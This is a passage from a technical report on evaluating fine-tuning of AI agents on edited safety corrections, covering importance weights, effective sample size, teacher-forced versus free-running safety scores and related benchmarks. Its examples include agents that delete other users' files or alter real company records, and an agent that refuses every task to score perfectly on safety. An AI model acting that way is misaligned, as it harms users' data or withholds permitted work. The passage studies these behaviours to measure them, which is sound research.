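$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n}\approx\exp(-Ts^2)$$

With $s=0.3$, a typical ratio for one turn lies between 0.74 and 1.35, which looks harmless.

| Turns | Effective fraction | Effective records out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 366 |
| 10 | 41% | 163 |
| 20 | 17% | 66 |
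| 50 | 1% | 4 |

The log-ratios of real turns are correlated. For example, a teacher with a wordy style is wordy at every turn. If each pair of turns has a correlation of 0.2, the variance at 20 turns rises from 1.8 to 8.64 and the effective fraction falls from 17% to 0.02%.

The effective sample size can also miss a large difference between edited records and the agent's behaviour. It measures only how unequal the weights are, so multiplying every weight by the same number leaves it unchanged. Suppose 400 edited records differ from the agent's behaviour only in the question to the owner, which the editor always writes and the agent writes with probability 0.02. Every weight is then 0.02, and the effective sample size is 400, the highest possible value. The average weight should be 1, but here it is 0.02 because every record contains a question the agent would write only 2% of the time. A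 developer should therefore report both the effective sample size and the average weight.

### When the sample hides its own problem

An effective sample size computed from the records is always at least 1, so for 400 records it is at least 0.25% of the total, even if the true fraction is 0.02%. The sample probably misses the rare records with very large weights, which also pulls the average weight below 1. A low average can therefore mean either that the data lack some of the agent's behaviour or that the sample is too small.

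Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, check the largest weights for signs of what the sample is missing. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the upper tail of the weights and estimate its shape parameter $k$. The distribution has a finite variance only if $k$ is below 0.5 and a finite mean only if it is below 1. They treat estimates as unreliable when the fitted $k$ exceeds about 0.7, or a lower limit for small samples (about 0.62 for 400 records). The fit cannot give information about a behaviour that is absent from the data.

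There is also a direct answer to how many records would be enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that the necessary number is roughly $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$, as long as the log-weight does not vary too much around its mean. The divergence here measures how much less probable the agent's own rollouts are under the process that produced the data. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related bound from the standard relation between the two quantities:

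$$\mathrm{ESS}\le n\,\exp(-D_{\mathrm{KL}})$$

For the log-normal weights, the divergence is $Ts^2/2$, which is 2.25 nats at 50 turns. The bound then allows an effective sample size of up to 11% of the trajectories, but the true figure is 1%. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size, but a large divergence rules it out. If the agent and the data differ by only 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over the folder run's 1,200 tokens is 24 nats, and the required number of trajectories is about 26 billion.

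The log-normal formula is probably too optimistic for edited data. Li and colleagues tested it on single-token ratios from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Under the formula, the effective fraction should have fallen to one half at an average log-ratio of −0.35 nats, but the measured fraction did so at −0.15. The difference between the two policies was concentrated in a few tokens with extreme ratios, and a safety edit concentrates it even more.

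### Ratios that look healthier

Reinforcement learning methods often avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. Suppose each turn of the folder run has 60 tokens and the turn's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3. A single token's log-ratio then has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the effective fraction over tokens is 99.85%. The effective fraction over the whole 20-turn trajectory is still 17%.

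Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A per-token ratio compares the choice of the next token given the history. Li and colleagues point out that the weight of a history is the product of all the earlier ratios, and that per-token weighting leaves this product out. Per-token weighting therefore measures action mismatch but not history mismatch.

Another option is to divide the log-weight by the number of tokens, which gives the log of the geometric mean of the token ratios. Huang and colleagues describe a method that uses this mean, GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization). A 1,200-token trajectory that is a million times rarer among the agent's rollouts than in the data gets a length-normalised ratio of 0.989. The normalised ratio is useful for comparing average drift between trajectories of different lengths, but it no longer measures how common a trajectory is among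 the agent's rollouts relative to the data.

What it does describe follows from a result about *tempering*, which raises each weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, show that, after normalisation, the tempered weights are exact importance weights for a different policy, proportional to

$$\pi^{\alpha}\,\mu^{1-\alpha}$$

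With $\alpha=1$ this is the agent's policy, and with $\alpha=0$ it is the process that generated the data. For trajectories of 1,200 tokens, length normalisation is equivalent to setting $\alpha=1/1200$. The healthy-looking weights are therefore those of a policy almost identical to the process that generated the data.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues choose, for each prompt's set of responses, the largest $\alpha$ that brings the effective sample size up to a set target. They trained two small models on mathematics, using responses from a copy of each model that was 32 updates old. Average accuracy was 44.4% for one model and 18.5% for the other, compared with 42.3% and 16.2% for the best alternatives.

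After tempering, the effective sample size is no longer useful as a warning, because the method forces it to meet the target. The exponent can be used instead, since a smaller exponent means a greater distance. In the log-normal example with 50 turns, reaching an effective fraction of one half requires $\alpha=0.39$.

Clipping, also called truncation, sets a maximum for the weights, and masking drops the extreme ones. If the weight of 11 in the earlier example is clipped to 2, the effective sample size rises from 3.1 to 9.3 although the data are the same. To measure distance, the developer should therefore compute the effective sample size from the raw weights.

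### Warnings from asynchronous training and a stroke registry

The best evidence on effective sample size comes from asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which an older copy of a model generates the training text while the trainer updates a newer one. The text's probability can be computed under both copies, so the denominator of each importance weight is known.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with text up to ten updates old. They weighted whole responses and capped the weights at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than the other clipping and masking methods they tried. The effective fraction declined and then collapsed, and then the divergence between the two copies jumped and accuracy fell sharply. To prevent this, they multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective fraction to its value with fresh text,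 so a drop to a quarter of that value halves the learning rate. Together with a change that reduces the variance of the updates, this kept training stable with text up to 128 updates old. On a task with tool calls, training with text two updates old reached the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

The method included both changes, so its success does not show how much reacting to the sample size helped. The order of events is still good evidence that the sample size can give an early warning. Huang and colleagues compare the effective fraction with its value under fresh text because numerical differences between the programs can push even that value below 1.

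Li and colleagues found a more precise turning point. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles while the copy that generated the text kept its initial weights. With per-token importance weights, the model's divergence from ordinary training stayed within the noise floor until step 11, when the effective fraction of the token ratios fell below one half. By step 30 the divergence was 152 times the noise floor. Accuracy fell from 33.4% at the start to 0.5% at the end, while ordinary training reached 57.6%. Updating the generating copy whenever the fraction fell below one half raised the average final accuracy to 36.6%, although one of three runs still collapsed. A method that also clipped the ratios and corrected for numerical differences reached 51.9%.

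They did not try other thresholds, and one half per token should not be used as a rule for whole trajectories. If tokens were independent, a fraction of one half per token would multiply to about $10^{-30}$ over 100 tokens. The weights of whole responses must have been useless long before step 11, while per-token training still worked.

Their results also show that the measured divergence depends on which data it is computed on. When the old copy was not updated, two of three runs of the more elaborate method fell below their starting accuracy, yet the divergence computed on the old copy's histories stayed at the noise floor. The damage appeared only in the trained model's own responses, where about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave very low probability. A distance computed only on existing records can miss such damage.

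Collapse can also happen with short trajectories. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained a policy to choose medication against blood clots, using the records of 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry. Each record had only two decisions, with six options each. When Rhee weighted the records to evaluate the learned policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21%. A common rule of thumb requires 10%. The main cause was one treatment, an anticoagulant alone. Physicians prescribed it in 2.5% of cases, and the learned policy recommended it far more often for patients with an irregular heartbeat. A safety correction creates the reverse mismatch when it is common in the data and rare in the agent's behaviour.

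The largest weight in the registry was $9.8\times10^{14}$. The numerator of a weight is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the denominator, the estimated probability of the physicians' two choices together, must have been about $10^{-15}$ or less. No data set of this size can support such an estimate, which suggests that the weight depends heavily on how the physicians' behaviour was modelled. A model fitted to a few hundred human edits could produce equally extreme weights for the same reason.

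### Rewriting the data before weighting it

One can also reduce a large distance first instead of correcting for it with weights. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap* for about 48,000 mathematics problems with expert solutions. They sampled ten solutions per problem from the model about to be trained and kept a correct one if there was any. If not, they showed the model the expert's solution and gave it ten more attempts to solve the problem in its own way. They used the expert's text only if these also failed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of the final solutions came from the first ten attempts, 24% from the attempts made after seeing the expert's solution, and 16% from the expert.

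Rewriting raised the average log-probability of a solution from −184 to −83 nats on problems the model could already solve, but only from −281 to −259 on problems that needed the expert's solution. These totals also depend on solution length, so some of the change may come from shorter text. The retold expert solutions resemble safety corrections more closely, because they contain something the model did not do on its own.

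Zhao and colleagues then weighted each token during training. They did not know the token's probability under the data process, so they set the denominator to about 1, which makes the weight the model's own probability for the token. This would be a true importance ratio only if the data process were certain to write that token, so their claim that the combined method is unbiased does not hold in general. A correction with a probability of 0.02 under the model would contribute one fiftieth of its usual gradient, much as it would with the losses that suppress confident conflicts.

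The weighting nevertheless worked well in mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning on expert solutions | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning on rewritten data | 30.3% | 19.1% |
| Weighted training on expert solutions | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Weighted training on rewritten data | 42.0% | 24.1% |

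Weighting alone helped both models more than rewriting alone. Because the weights are larger for tokens the model already considers probable, the gain may come more from protecting existing abilities than from correcting for the source of the data. The rows without weights are the better evidence on distance. In those rows, bringing the solutions closer to the model's own behaviour improved ordinary fine-tuning by 7 to 8 percentage points.

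### What a collapse means for plain fine-tuning

Plain supervised fine-tuning gives every token the same weight in the loss, however improbable its trajectory is under the agent's policy. It has no importance weights, so unequal weights cannot destabilise it the way they destabilise asynchronous training.

Adding exact weights would even defeat the purpose. If the data can contain everything the agent does, the expected weighted update is

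$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\sum_{\tau}\pi(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)=\nabla\sum_{\tau}\pi(\tau)=0$$

where the sums run over all trajectories $\tau$. The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1. Weighted in this way, the data look like the agent's own behaviour, and imitating one's own behaviour changes nothing. Weights make sense when a reward also says which trajectories are better. Fine-tuning on corrections is meant to move the agent towards the data.

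A collapsed effective sample size therefore shows that the data are too far from the agent's current behaviour to give reliable estimates of it. It does not by itself show that fine-tuning will fail. With Li and colleagues' 8-bit inference software, the log-ratio for long responses stayed at 8.9 nats, yet a correction without importance weights matched the 46.5% accuracy of ordinary training, because the numerical error did not grow as the model learned.

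The results of *Mind the Gap* fit the view that distance can do harm. Fine-tuning on expert solutions lowered Llama's accuracy and slightly raised Qwen's, and the solutions were less likely under Llama than under Qwen in all three groups of problems. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in their earlier training and learning rates. Zhao and colleagues also did not report effective sample sizes. Nearly equal weights do not guarantee success, since the larger agent of Lauffer and colleagues became much worse after training on its own successful rollouts.

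To find the cause of a collapse, the developer can plot each record's cumulative log-weight turn by turn. In the folder example, a single drop at turn 12 followed by a flat line would come from the correction. If the line keeps moving at every later turn, the model that wrote the continuation differs from the agent throughout, even on routine steps such as listing a directory.

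## Comparing safety on supplied histories with safety in the agent's own runs

Measuring the gap between safety on supplied histories and safety in the agent's own runs requires a trained agent, unlike measuring likelihood, coverage or importance weights. The gap can help explain why training failed, but it can't be used to screen the data before training.

The *teacher-forced score* is the share of the agent's actions that are safe when it continues edited records of tasks it did not train on. The developer cuts each record before one of its turns, usually the corrected one, and the agent writes the next action. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether that action is safe, and no tool needs to run. The agent writes the whole action itself, whereas in training the record also supplies the earlier tokens of each action.

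For the *free-running score*, the agent receives only the instructions and a fresh copy of the environment. It works until it finishes or reaches the turn limit, and the judge reads the trajectory. The score is the share of runs without an unsafe action.

Suppose an agent has trained on edited folder records. When the developer tests it at every turn of the held-out records, 98% of its actions are safe, but when it works alone, only 45% of its runs are safe. History mismatch may account for only part of this raw gap of 53 percentage points.

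### Keeping the two tests comparable

Some of the gap can come from differences between the tests. Editors mostly work on runs that went wrong, so the tasks in edited records tend to be harder than average. The free runs should therefore use the same held-out tasks. Both tests also need the deployment prompt and the same tool definitions and harness. If a language model invented the tool results in the records but the free runs use real tools, that difference may also explain part of the gap.

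If a developer uses different decoding temperatures in the two tests, the results can differ even when the histories are identical. Suppose that at some turn the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to asking the owner and 0.4 to deleting the files. If the first test uses a temperature of zero, the agent always picks the more likely action, and the turn counts as safe every time. If the second test uses a temperature of 1, the agent deletes the files in about four runs out of ten.

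Keeping the judging the same is harder. In the first test, the judge is given one proposed action. In the second, it is also given the tool outputs and the folder's final state, so it may detect harm it would have missed in the first. The developer can avoid this by splitting the free runs into turns and giving the judge the same amount of context as in the first test. Having it judge the complete trajectory as well then shows how much the extra information changes the verdict.

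Small errors by the judge also add up over a run. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe turns, it will flag $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%, of perfectly safe 20-turn runs. People should therefore check a sample of its verdicts, using the same pass mark as the score. In *AgentBoundary*, human and automatic ratings of the risk in an agent's tool calls, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed by at most one point in 96.7% of comparisons. But a run passes with a 2 and fails with a 1, so a one-point difference can change whether it counts as safe.

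An agent that refuses every task gets a perfect safety score on both tests, so the developer should also report how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

### How much of the gap comes from run length

A run of 20 turns has 20 chances to go wrong. If each action is safe with probability 0.98 and failures are independent, the share of safe runs is

$$0.98^{20}=66.8\%$$

even without any history mismatch. Run length then accounts for 31 of the 53 points, and about 22 remain to be explained. The 45% of safe runs corresponds to $0.45^{1/20}$, or 96.1%, safe actions per turn. That is only two points below 98%, but it means the agent fails almost twice as often at each turn.

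Failures are unlikely to be independent, because some tasks offer many opportunities for unsafe actions and others offer almost none. Suppose the agent acts unsafely at 20% of turns in one tenth of the tasks and never in the rest. It still averages 98% safe actions per turn, but without history mismatch, 90% of its runs would be safe. Such clustering makes a result of 45% safe runs harder to explain without mismatch.

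At the opposite extreme, no run contains more than one unsafe action. Runs average $20\times0.02=0.4$ unsafe actions, so 40% of them would be unsafe. This is the maximum, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. An average of 98% safety per turn is therefore compatible with anything from 60% to 98% safe runs. A result of 45% is below that range, so at least 15 percentage points of the shortfall must have another cause.

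These figures assume that the 98% is an average over all turns. Many developers would test only the corrected turns, where the agent decides whether to do something dangerous. If a typical folder run contains two such decisions and the agent gets 98% of them right, about 96% of runs should be safe. Run length would then explain only about two of the 53 points, and raising 0.98 to the twentieth power would wrongly attribute most of the gap to it. The exponent should be the number of comparable decisions in the agent's own runs.

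The free-running score can also be higher than the score on supplied histories. Edited histories often lead right up to a harmful action, but a well-trained agent may avoid getting that far, for example by checking who owns the files at turn 3. If the agent is safe on 80% of the supplied histories but reaches such a situation in only one run out of ten, 98% of its runs will be safe.

One can also break down the free-running score without assuming independence. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, do this for neural networks that continue strings of letters. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the probability that step $j$ goes wrong when all earlier steps were right. The probability that all $k$ steps are right is exactly

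$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-\epsilon_j)$$

The developer can estimate these probabilities for an agent by noting the turn of the first unsafe action in each run. The table shows invented results for 200 runs.

| Turns | Runs still safe at the start | Runs with their first unsafe action here | Failure rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 200 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 6–10 | 190 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 11–15 | 171 | 41 | 5.3% |
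| 16–20 | 130 | 40 | 7.1% |

At the end, 90 of the 200 runs (45%) are still safe. The rising failure rate could mean that the agent's histories become less and less like the training data. It could also mean that the dangerous decisions come late, because an agent has to look through a folder before it deletes anything. The teacher-forced score for the same turns helps distinguish these explanations. If the agent also fails 7% of the time on supplied histories from turns 16 to 20, late turns are simply more dangerous.

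A run counts as unsafe once it contains one unsafe action, so later errors, including the error growth described in imitation learning theory, don't change the share of safe runs. Any history mismatch that contributed to the 45% must therefore have come from harmless departures before the first unsafe action, such as a failed search or a different order of commands. To see whether one unsafe action leads to others, the developer has to count the unsafe actions in each run.

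### Restarting the agent on its own histories

A more direct test removes the effect of run length. The developer lets the trained agent work on the held-out tasks, saves its context at every turn, and draws some of these histories at random. The agent then writes a new next action for each one, and the single-turn judge scores it. This score and the teacher-forced score both measure single turns, and they differ mainly in where the histories came from. A fall from 98% on the supplied histories to 96% on the agent's own would suggest that the change in histories lowers safety. If the score stays at 98%, the developer should look for differences in the judge, the decoding or the tools.

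The choice of histories must not depend on what the agent did next. If the developer restarts the agent only at points just before its unsafe actions, that selection will lower the safety score. Histories that already contain an unsafe action need a separate score, since the edited records may contain no unsafe actions.

A lower score on the agent's own histories may also mean that they contain harder decisions. One remedy is to compare only histories of the same class, such as those in which the owner's name appeared many turns earlier. Another is to test a second model, such as the one that wrote the corrections, on both sets. If its score drops as much as the agent's, the decisions are probably harder for any model, and unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation.

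A test needs about 1,200 histories in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 96.1% at the 5% significance level. It needs more if many of the histories come from the same runs, because those histories are not independent. Testing only the dangerous decisions is more efficient. If each run has two of them, 45% safe runs corresponds to 67% safe decisions, and a few dozen histories would be enough to distinguish that from 98%.

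*On-policy evaluation* means letting the agent act and judging the result. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate the same result from another process's runs. The teacher-forced score falls in between, since the agent chooses the actions but the data supply the histories. Giving more weight to histories that are common in the agent's rollouts can move the score closer to an on-policy estimate.

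Suppose the held-out data contain 400 histories in which the owner's name is in the latest listing, 40 in which it is only in an early listing, and 40 in which the agent arrived through a link. The agent acts safely in 98%, 90% and 80% of them respectively, which averages 95.8%. If 70%, 20% and 10% of the agent's own histories belong to these classes, the weighted average is

$$0.7\times98\%+0.2\times90\%+0.1\times80\%=94.6\%$$

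The estimate has the same limits as coverage measured with hand-made classes, and its percentages should come from rollouts of the trained agent. Once the developer has those rollouts, judging them directly is usually better.

### Why matching the recorded action is not enough

Loss on held-out records and the rate at which the agent reproduces the recorded correction need no judge, but both measures penalise safe alternatives. For example, instead of asking the owner, the agent might leave the files alone or free space by deleting its own temporary files. The measures can also be too lenient, since a command that deletes the wrong folder may differ from the right command by a single token.

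Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, analysed this problem for agents that operate phones and websites from screenshots. They studied task completion, but their argument also applies to safety. They call a reward *partially verifiable* if a match with the recorded action shows that a step was valid, but a mismatch doesn't show whether it was valid, because several actions may be.

They give an example with one decision and three possible actions. The recorded action and an alternative are both valid, and the third makes the task fail.

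| | Recorded action | Valid alternative | Invalid action | Offline score | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second policy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

From the first policy to the second, the offline score doubles while true success falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The example has only one situation, so history mismatch can't explain the result. In a safety correction, the first policy might usually leave the files alone and the second might delete them half the time, yet the second would score higher on a count of exact matches.

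Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability $J$ that an agent completes a task of $H$ steps:

$$J\ge 1-H\,C\,(1-M-\bar\eta)$$

On the histories in the data, $M$ is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action, and $\bar\eta$ is the average probability that it takes another valid action. $C$ is the largest ratio, at any step, of a situation's frequency in the agent's runs to its frequency in the data. This is the concentrability coefficient computed over situations only, ignoring actions. The bound assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid step and that the data include every situation the agent reaches.

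With $H=20$, $M=0.70$, $\bar\eta=0.28$ and $C=1$, the lower bound is 60%, the same as in the run-length calculation. With $C=2$, it falls to 20%. An offline matching test measures only $M$, so it can mislead if training changes either of the other two quantities.

The bound is more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting success rates. For a language-model agent, the situation is the whole history, and a 12-turn history can occur only at turn 12. If the data consist of 20-turn runs, only a twentieth of the histories in the data come from any given turn, while all of the agent's histories at that turn do. This makes $C$ at least 20, even for an agent that behaves exactly like the data. The bound in the example then becomes −700%, which is uninformative. Averaging the agent's histories over all turns before taking the ratio would remove this factor of 20.

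Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints from reinforcement learning on recorded steps. Some training runs included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The correlation between accuracy on recorded phone steps and success on live phone tasks was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. They conclude that the penalty makes accuracy on recorded steps a better predictor of live success. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their significance levels imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. The two correlations therefore differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, and checkpoints from the same training run are not independent.

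Their other experiments show that an offline score can rank models wrongly. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | Recorded web steps matched | Recorded phone steps matched | Live phone tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 42.7% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Without the penalty | 43.8% | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| With the penalty, without written reasoning | 43.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% |

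The agent without written reasoning matched slightly more web steps than the first agent but completed fewer than half as many phone tasks. The best of the three agents did have the highest score on recorded phone steps, which is a good reason to use the same kind of task in both tests. But even that score was almost the same for the last two agents, although one completed far more tasks.

Matching recorded actions can also underrate an agent. The 8-billion-parameter version matched the recorded action on 64.3% of phone steps. If every mismatch were a fatal error, it would complete a five-step task only 11% of the time, but it completed 42.6% of the live tasks, which had a limit of 20 steps. Part of the gap may arise because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and an agent can sometimes undo a mistake, but many of the mismatched steps were probably acceptable.

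### Judging corrected reasoning by what follows

*AgentBoundary* applies the free-running test to safety corrections. It uses the corrections to train a separate 14-billion-parameter model, which rewrites the agent's reasoning before each action. The agent then chooses its action from the rewritten reasoning, and its parameters stay the same. Rewritten reasoning can change the next action, the tool result and every later decision, so the benchmark evaluates the complete run and the final state of the environment. Runs with and without the rewriting model use the same prompts, tools, software and judges.

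The test tasks come in related versions. In one, an agent must add a $50,000 invoice to a budget log. The harmless version uses alarming words such as "inject" and "fabricated" but keeps the invoice in an isolated test environment. The harmful version sounds like routine preparation for an audit but changes the company's real records. An agent that reacts only to suspicious wording will get both wrong.

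Across ten agents, the trained rewriting model raised completion of authorised but risky-sounding tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points. The share of safe runs on harmful but routine-sounding tasks rose by 5.4 points. Four of the agents also have a control in which an untrained model does the rewriting.

| Agent | Authorised tasks completed: no rewriting | Untrained | Trained | Safe runs on harmful tasks: no rewriting | Untrained | Trained |
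|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% | 56.4% | 58.9% | 91.2% | 89.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 97.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% | 41.9% | 50.8% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 94.1% |

The control shows that, for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, most of the additional completed tasks came from the rewriting step itself and did not require any corrections. The effect of the corrections is clearer in the safety scores, which were 6 to 12 points higher with the trained model than with the untrained one.

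Testing whole runs on several kinds of task also revealed a side effect. GPT-5.5's safety stayed at 99.5% on harmful tasks that sounded routine, but fell from 99.4% to 95.5% over all four kinds of task. A test limited to the situations that the corrections targeted might not have shown this drop.

The training data for the rewriting model contain some history mismatch. In those records, each action and tool result follows from the agent's original thought, and the corrected thought serves only as a training target. In use, the agent acts on the corrected thought, so after the first correction the rewriting model reads a history affected by its own corrections, which the records do not include. The runs still became safer, but the comparison covers only whole runs, so it can't show how much the mismatch reduced the improvement. Scoring single corrections on held-out records would add the missing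 measure of how well the model performs on supplied histories.

Even together, the two studies do not measure the gap between safety on supplied histories and safety in the agent's own runs. *GUI-Libra* reports both offline and live scores for task success, and *AgentBoundary* reports live scores for safety.

### Comparisons from driving and robot simulation

Researchers outside AI safety have compared the two kinds of test for longer. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) studied which errors on recorded driving data correlate with poor driving. They found that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently, and that choosing better validation data and a better error measure made the offline results considerably more informative about driving quality.

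A more recent example is a neural network that predicts how the four-legged robot ANYmal D will move, so that a walking controller can train in simulation. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) compared versions trained on their own predictions with versions trained on the true previous states (teacher forcing). The teacher-forced versions did better one step ahead, but after 100 steps (two seconds) on their own predictions, their errors were twice as large as those of the versions trained on their own predictions. Versions trained to predict only one step ahead had errors 2.6 times as large.

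Compressing the simulator had a similar effect. When Singh removed the smallest 30% of the network's weights, the simulator kept 90% of its advantage over a no-change forecast at one step ahead, but only 39% after two seconds.

Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published simulator, and all of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both at one step and in the longer eight-step test. Controllers trained in 13 of these copies still failed to walk, although controllers trained in the original could. The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and all the data are simulated. Even so, it gives a reason not to judge a free run by how closely it resembles the edited trajectory when the aim is safe behaviour.

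Singh measured errors at several distances between 1 and 368 steps, and a developer can test an agent in a similar way. The agent continues alone from a supplied history for 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns, and the judge records how many continuations are still safe. If the safe share drops between the second and fifth turns much faster than run length would explain, those turns are worth reading. Each continuation must start with the environment restored to its state at the end of the supplied history. Tian and colleagues found that rerunning old commands often fails to restore it, so it is worth saving the machine's state when collecting the original runs.

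## Which measures have predicted behaviour after training

A distance measured before training is useful if it predicts something about the trained agent. It might predict three separate outcomes: whether the agent acts more safely in its own runs, whether it becomes more skilled at the kind of task in the training data, and whether it keeps abilities that the training data did not involve, which researchers call retention. In the folder example, an agent could learn to free space faster, become worse at mathematics, and still delete other people's files.

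A measure can predict one of these outcomes but not the others, yet many studies report only one outcome or average several into a single score. Most of the evidence is about whether likelihood predicts skill and retention. Whether researchers computed the measure before training also matters, because only then could it help a developer choose data.

### Likelihood and skill

The largest test of perplexity is in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025). They trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten data sets of general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. The main comparison used ten of the base models and 1,000 examples per data set. They computed the perplexity of each data set under each base model and compared it with the change in score after training on twelve benchmarks,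 none of which tests safety or agents.

Across many models and tasks, training on data with lower perplexity led to larger gains. Perplexity predicted the gains better than text length or the similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark. The similarity measure resembles the embedding method for estimating coverage, but it compares the training data with the test questions rather than with the model's own output, so we can infer little about coverage from its poor performance.

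This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. There are only ten data sets for each base model, and three of those are parts of one collection, FLAN, which lowered scores on most benchmarks. If the FLAN texts also had high perplexity, they alone could produce much of the correlation. The base models also responded similarly to the data sets. Five principal components explained over 90% of the variation in the effects, so the ten models are far from ten independent tests. The average over benchmarks also mixes different outcomes, because a mathematics score measures skill after training on mathematics, but retention or general improvement after training on chat.

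Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, come closer to a controlled experiment because they vary only the response to each instruction. Their method, GRAPE, collects responses to the same instruction from several models and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model about to be trained. They tested it on four base models with about 80,800 instructions in programming, mathematics and logic. The table shows average scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks for two of the models.

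| Responses in the training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original data set | 32.7% | 36.8% |
| Written by Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool | 32.7% | 38.8% |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7% | 31.7% |
| Most probable under the model itself | 36.3% | 41.5% |

In a further test, they selected from existing responses to about 350,000 general instructions. Llama-3.1-8B again did better when trained on the most probable responses than on random ones, and training on the least probable responses lowered performance.

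This is the best evidence that likelihood predicts skill, though the most probable response may differ from the others in ways other than its distance from the model. Zhang and colleagues define the score as the probability of the whole response. Without a correction for length, this score favours short responses, and short solutions may be easier to learn from regardless of who wrote them.

They had also removed responses with wrong answers before ranking the rest by probability, so a probable but wrong response could not rank above a correct one. The equivalent for safety edits would be to check that several corrections of the same step are all safe, then rank them.

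### Likelihood and lost abilities

Perplexity has predicted retention less well. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned models on another model's answers to ordinary chat questions, and some of the trained models became much worse at mathematics. The perplexity of the answers correlated only weakly with this decline. Lists of three-digit numbers from the other model had higher perplexity but did much less harm. The researchers think the chat answers push a model into a style of reasoning it uses badly, while the lists do not change its reasoning style. If so, the damage depends on which tokens are surprising, which perplexity does not capture because it averages over all tokens.

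The opposite question is whether keeping a model close to its starting point protects its abilities. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained two 4-billion-parameter models on recorded runs of coding agents. Within each comparison they used the same runs and changed only the training objective:

- Plain fine-tuning imitates every agent token.
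- Fine-tuning with a penalty also discourages predictions that differ from the base model's.
- Proximal fine-tuning limits how far each update can move from a recent copy of the model.
- PG-SFT, their own method, imitates some turns more strongly than others.
- A control imitates every turn with the same strength, set to match the average under PG-SFT.

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the base model and the trained model, computed on 120 held-out runs. It is measured after training and compares two versions of the model, not the data and the agent. The table orders the results for Qwen3.5-4B by drift. Its last column gives the average score on three benchmarks outside the training task, which cover science questions, tool calls and short programming problems.

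| Objective | Drift | Coding-agent tasks solved, out of 89 | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 54 | 60.6% |
| Proximal | 0.0026 | 53 | 60.1% |
| Same strength for every turn | 0.0057 | 50 | 62.6% |
| PG-SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 60.7% |
| With penalty | 0.0431 | 57 | 51.6% |
| Plain | 0.0732 | 59 | 52.4% |

Staying closer to the base model was not associated with solving more tasks. In the main comparison, which leaves out the control, proximal fine-tuning stayed closest to the base model and solved the fewest tasks. On Qwen3.5-4B it solved 6 fewer tasks than plain fine-tuning, a difference of only about one standard error if the two results are independent. The difference is much clearer on the other model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which solved 12 tasks after proximal fine-tuning, 31 after plain fine-tuning and 18 before training.

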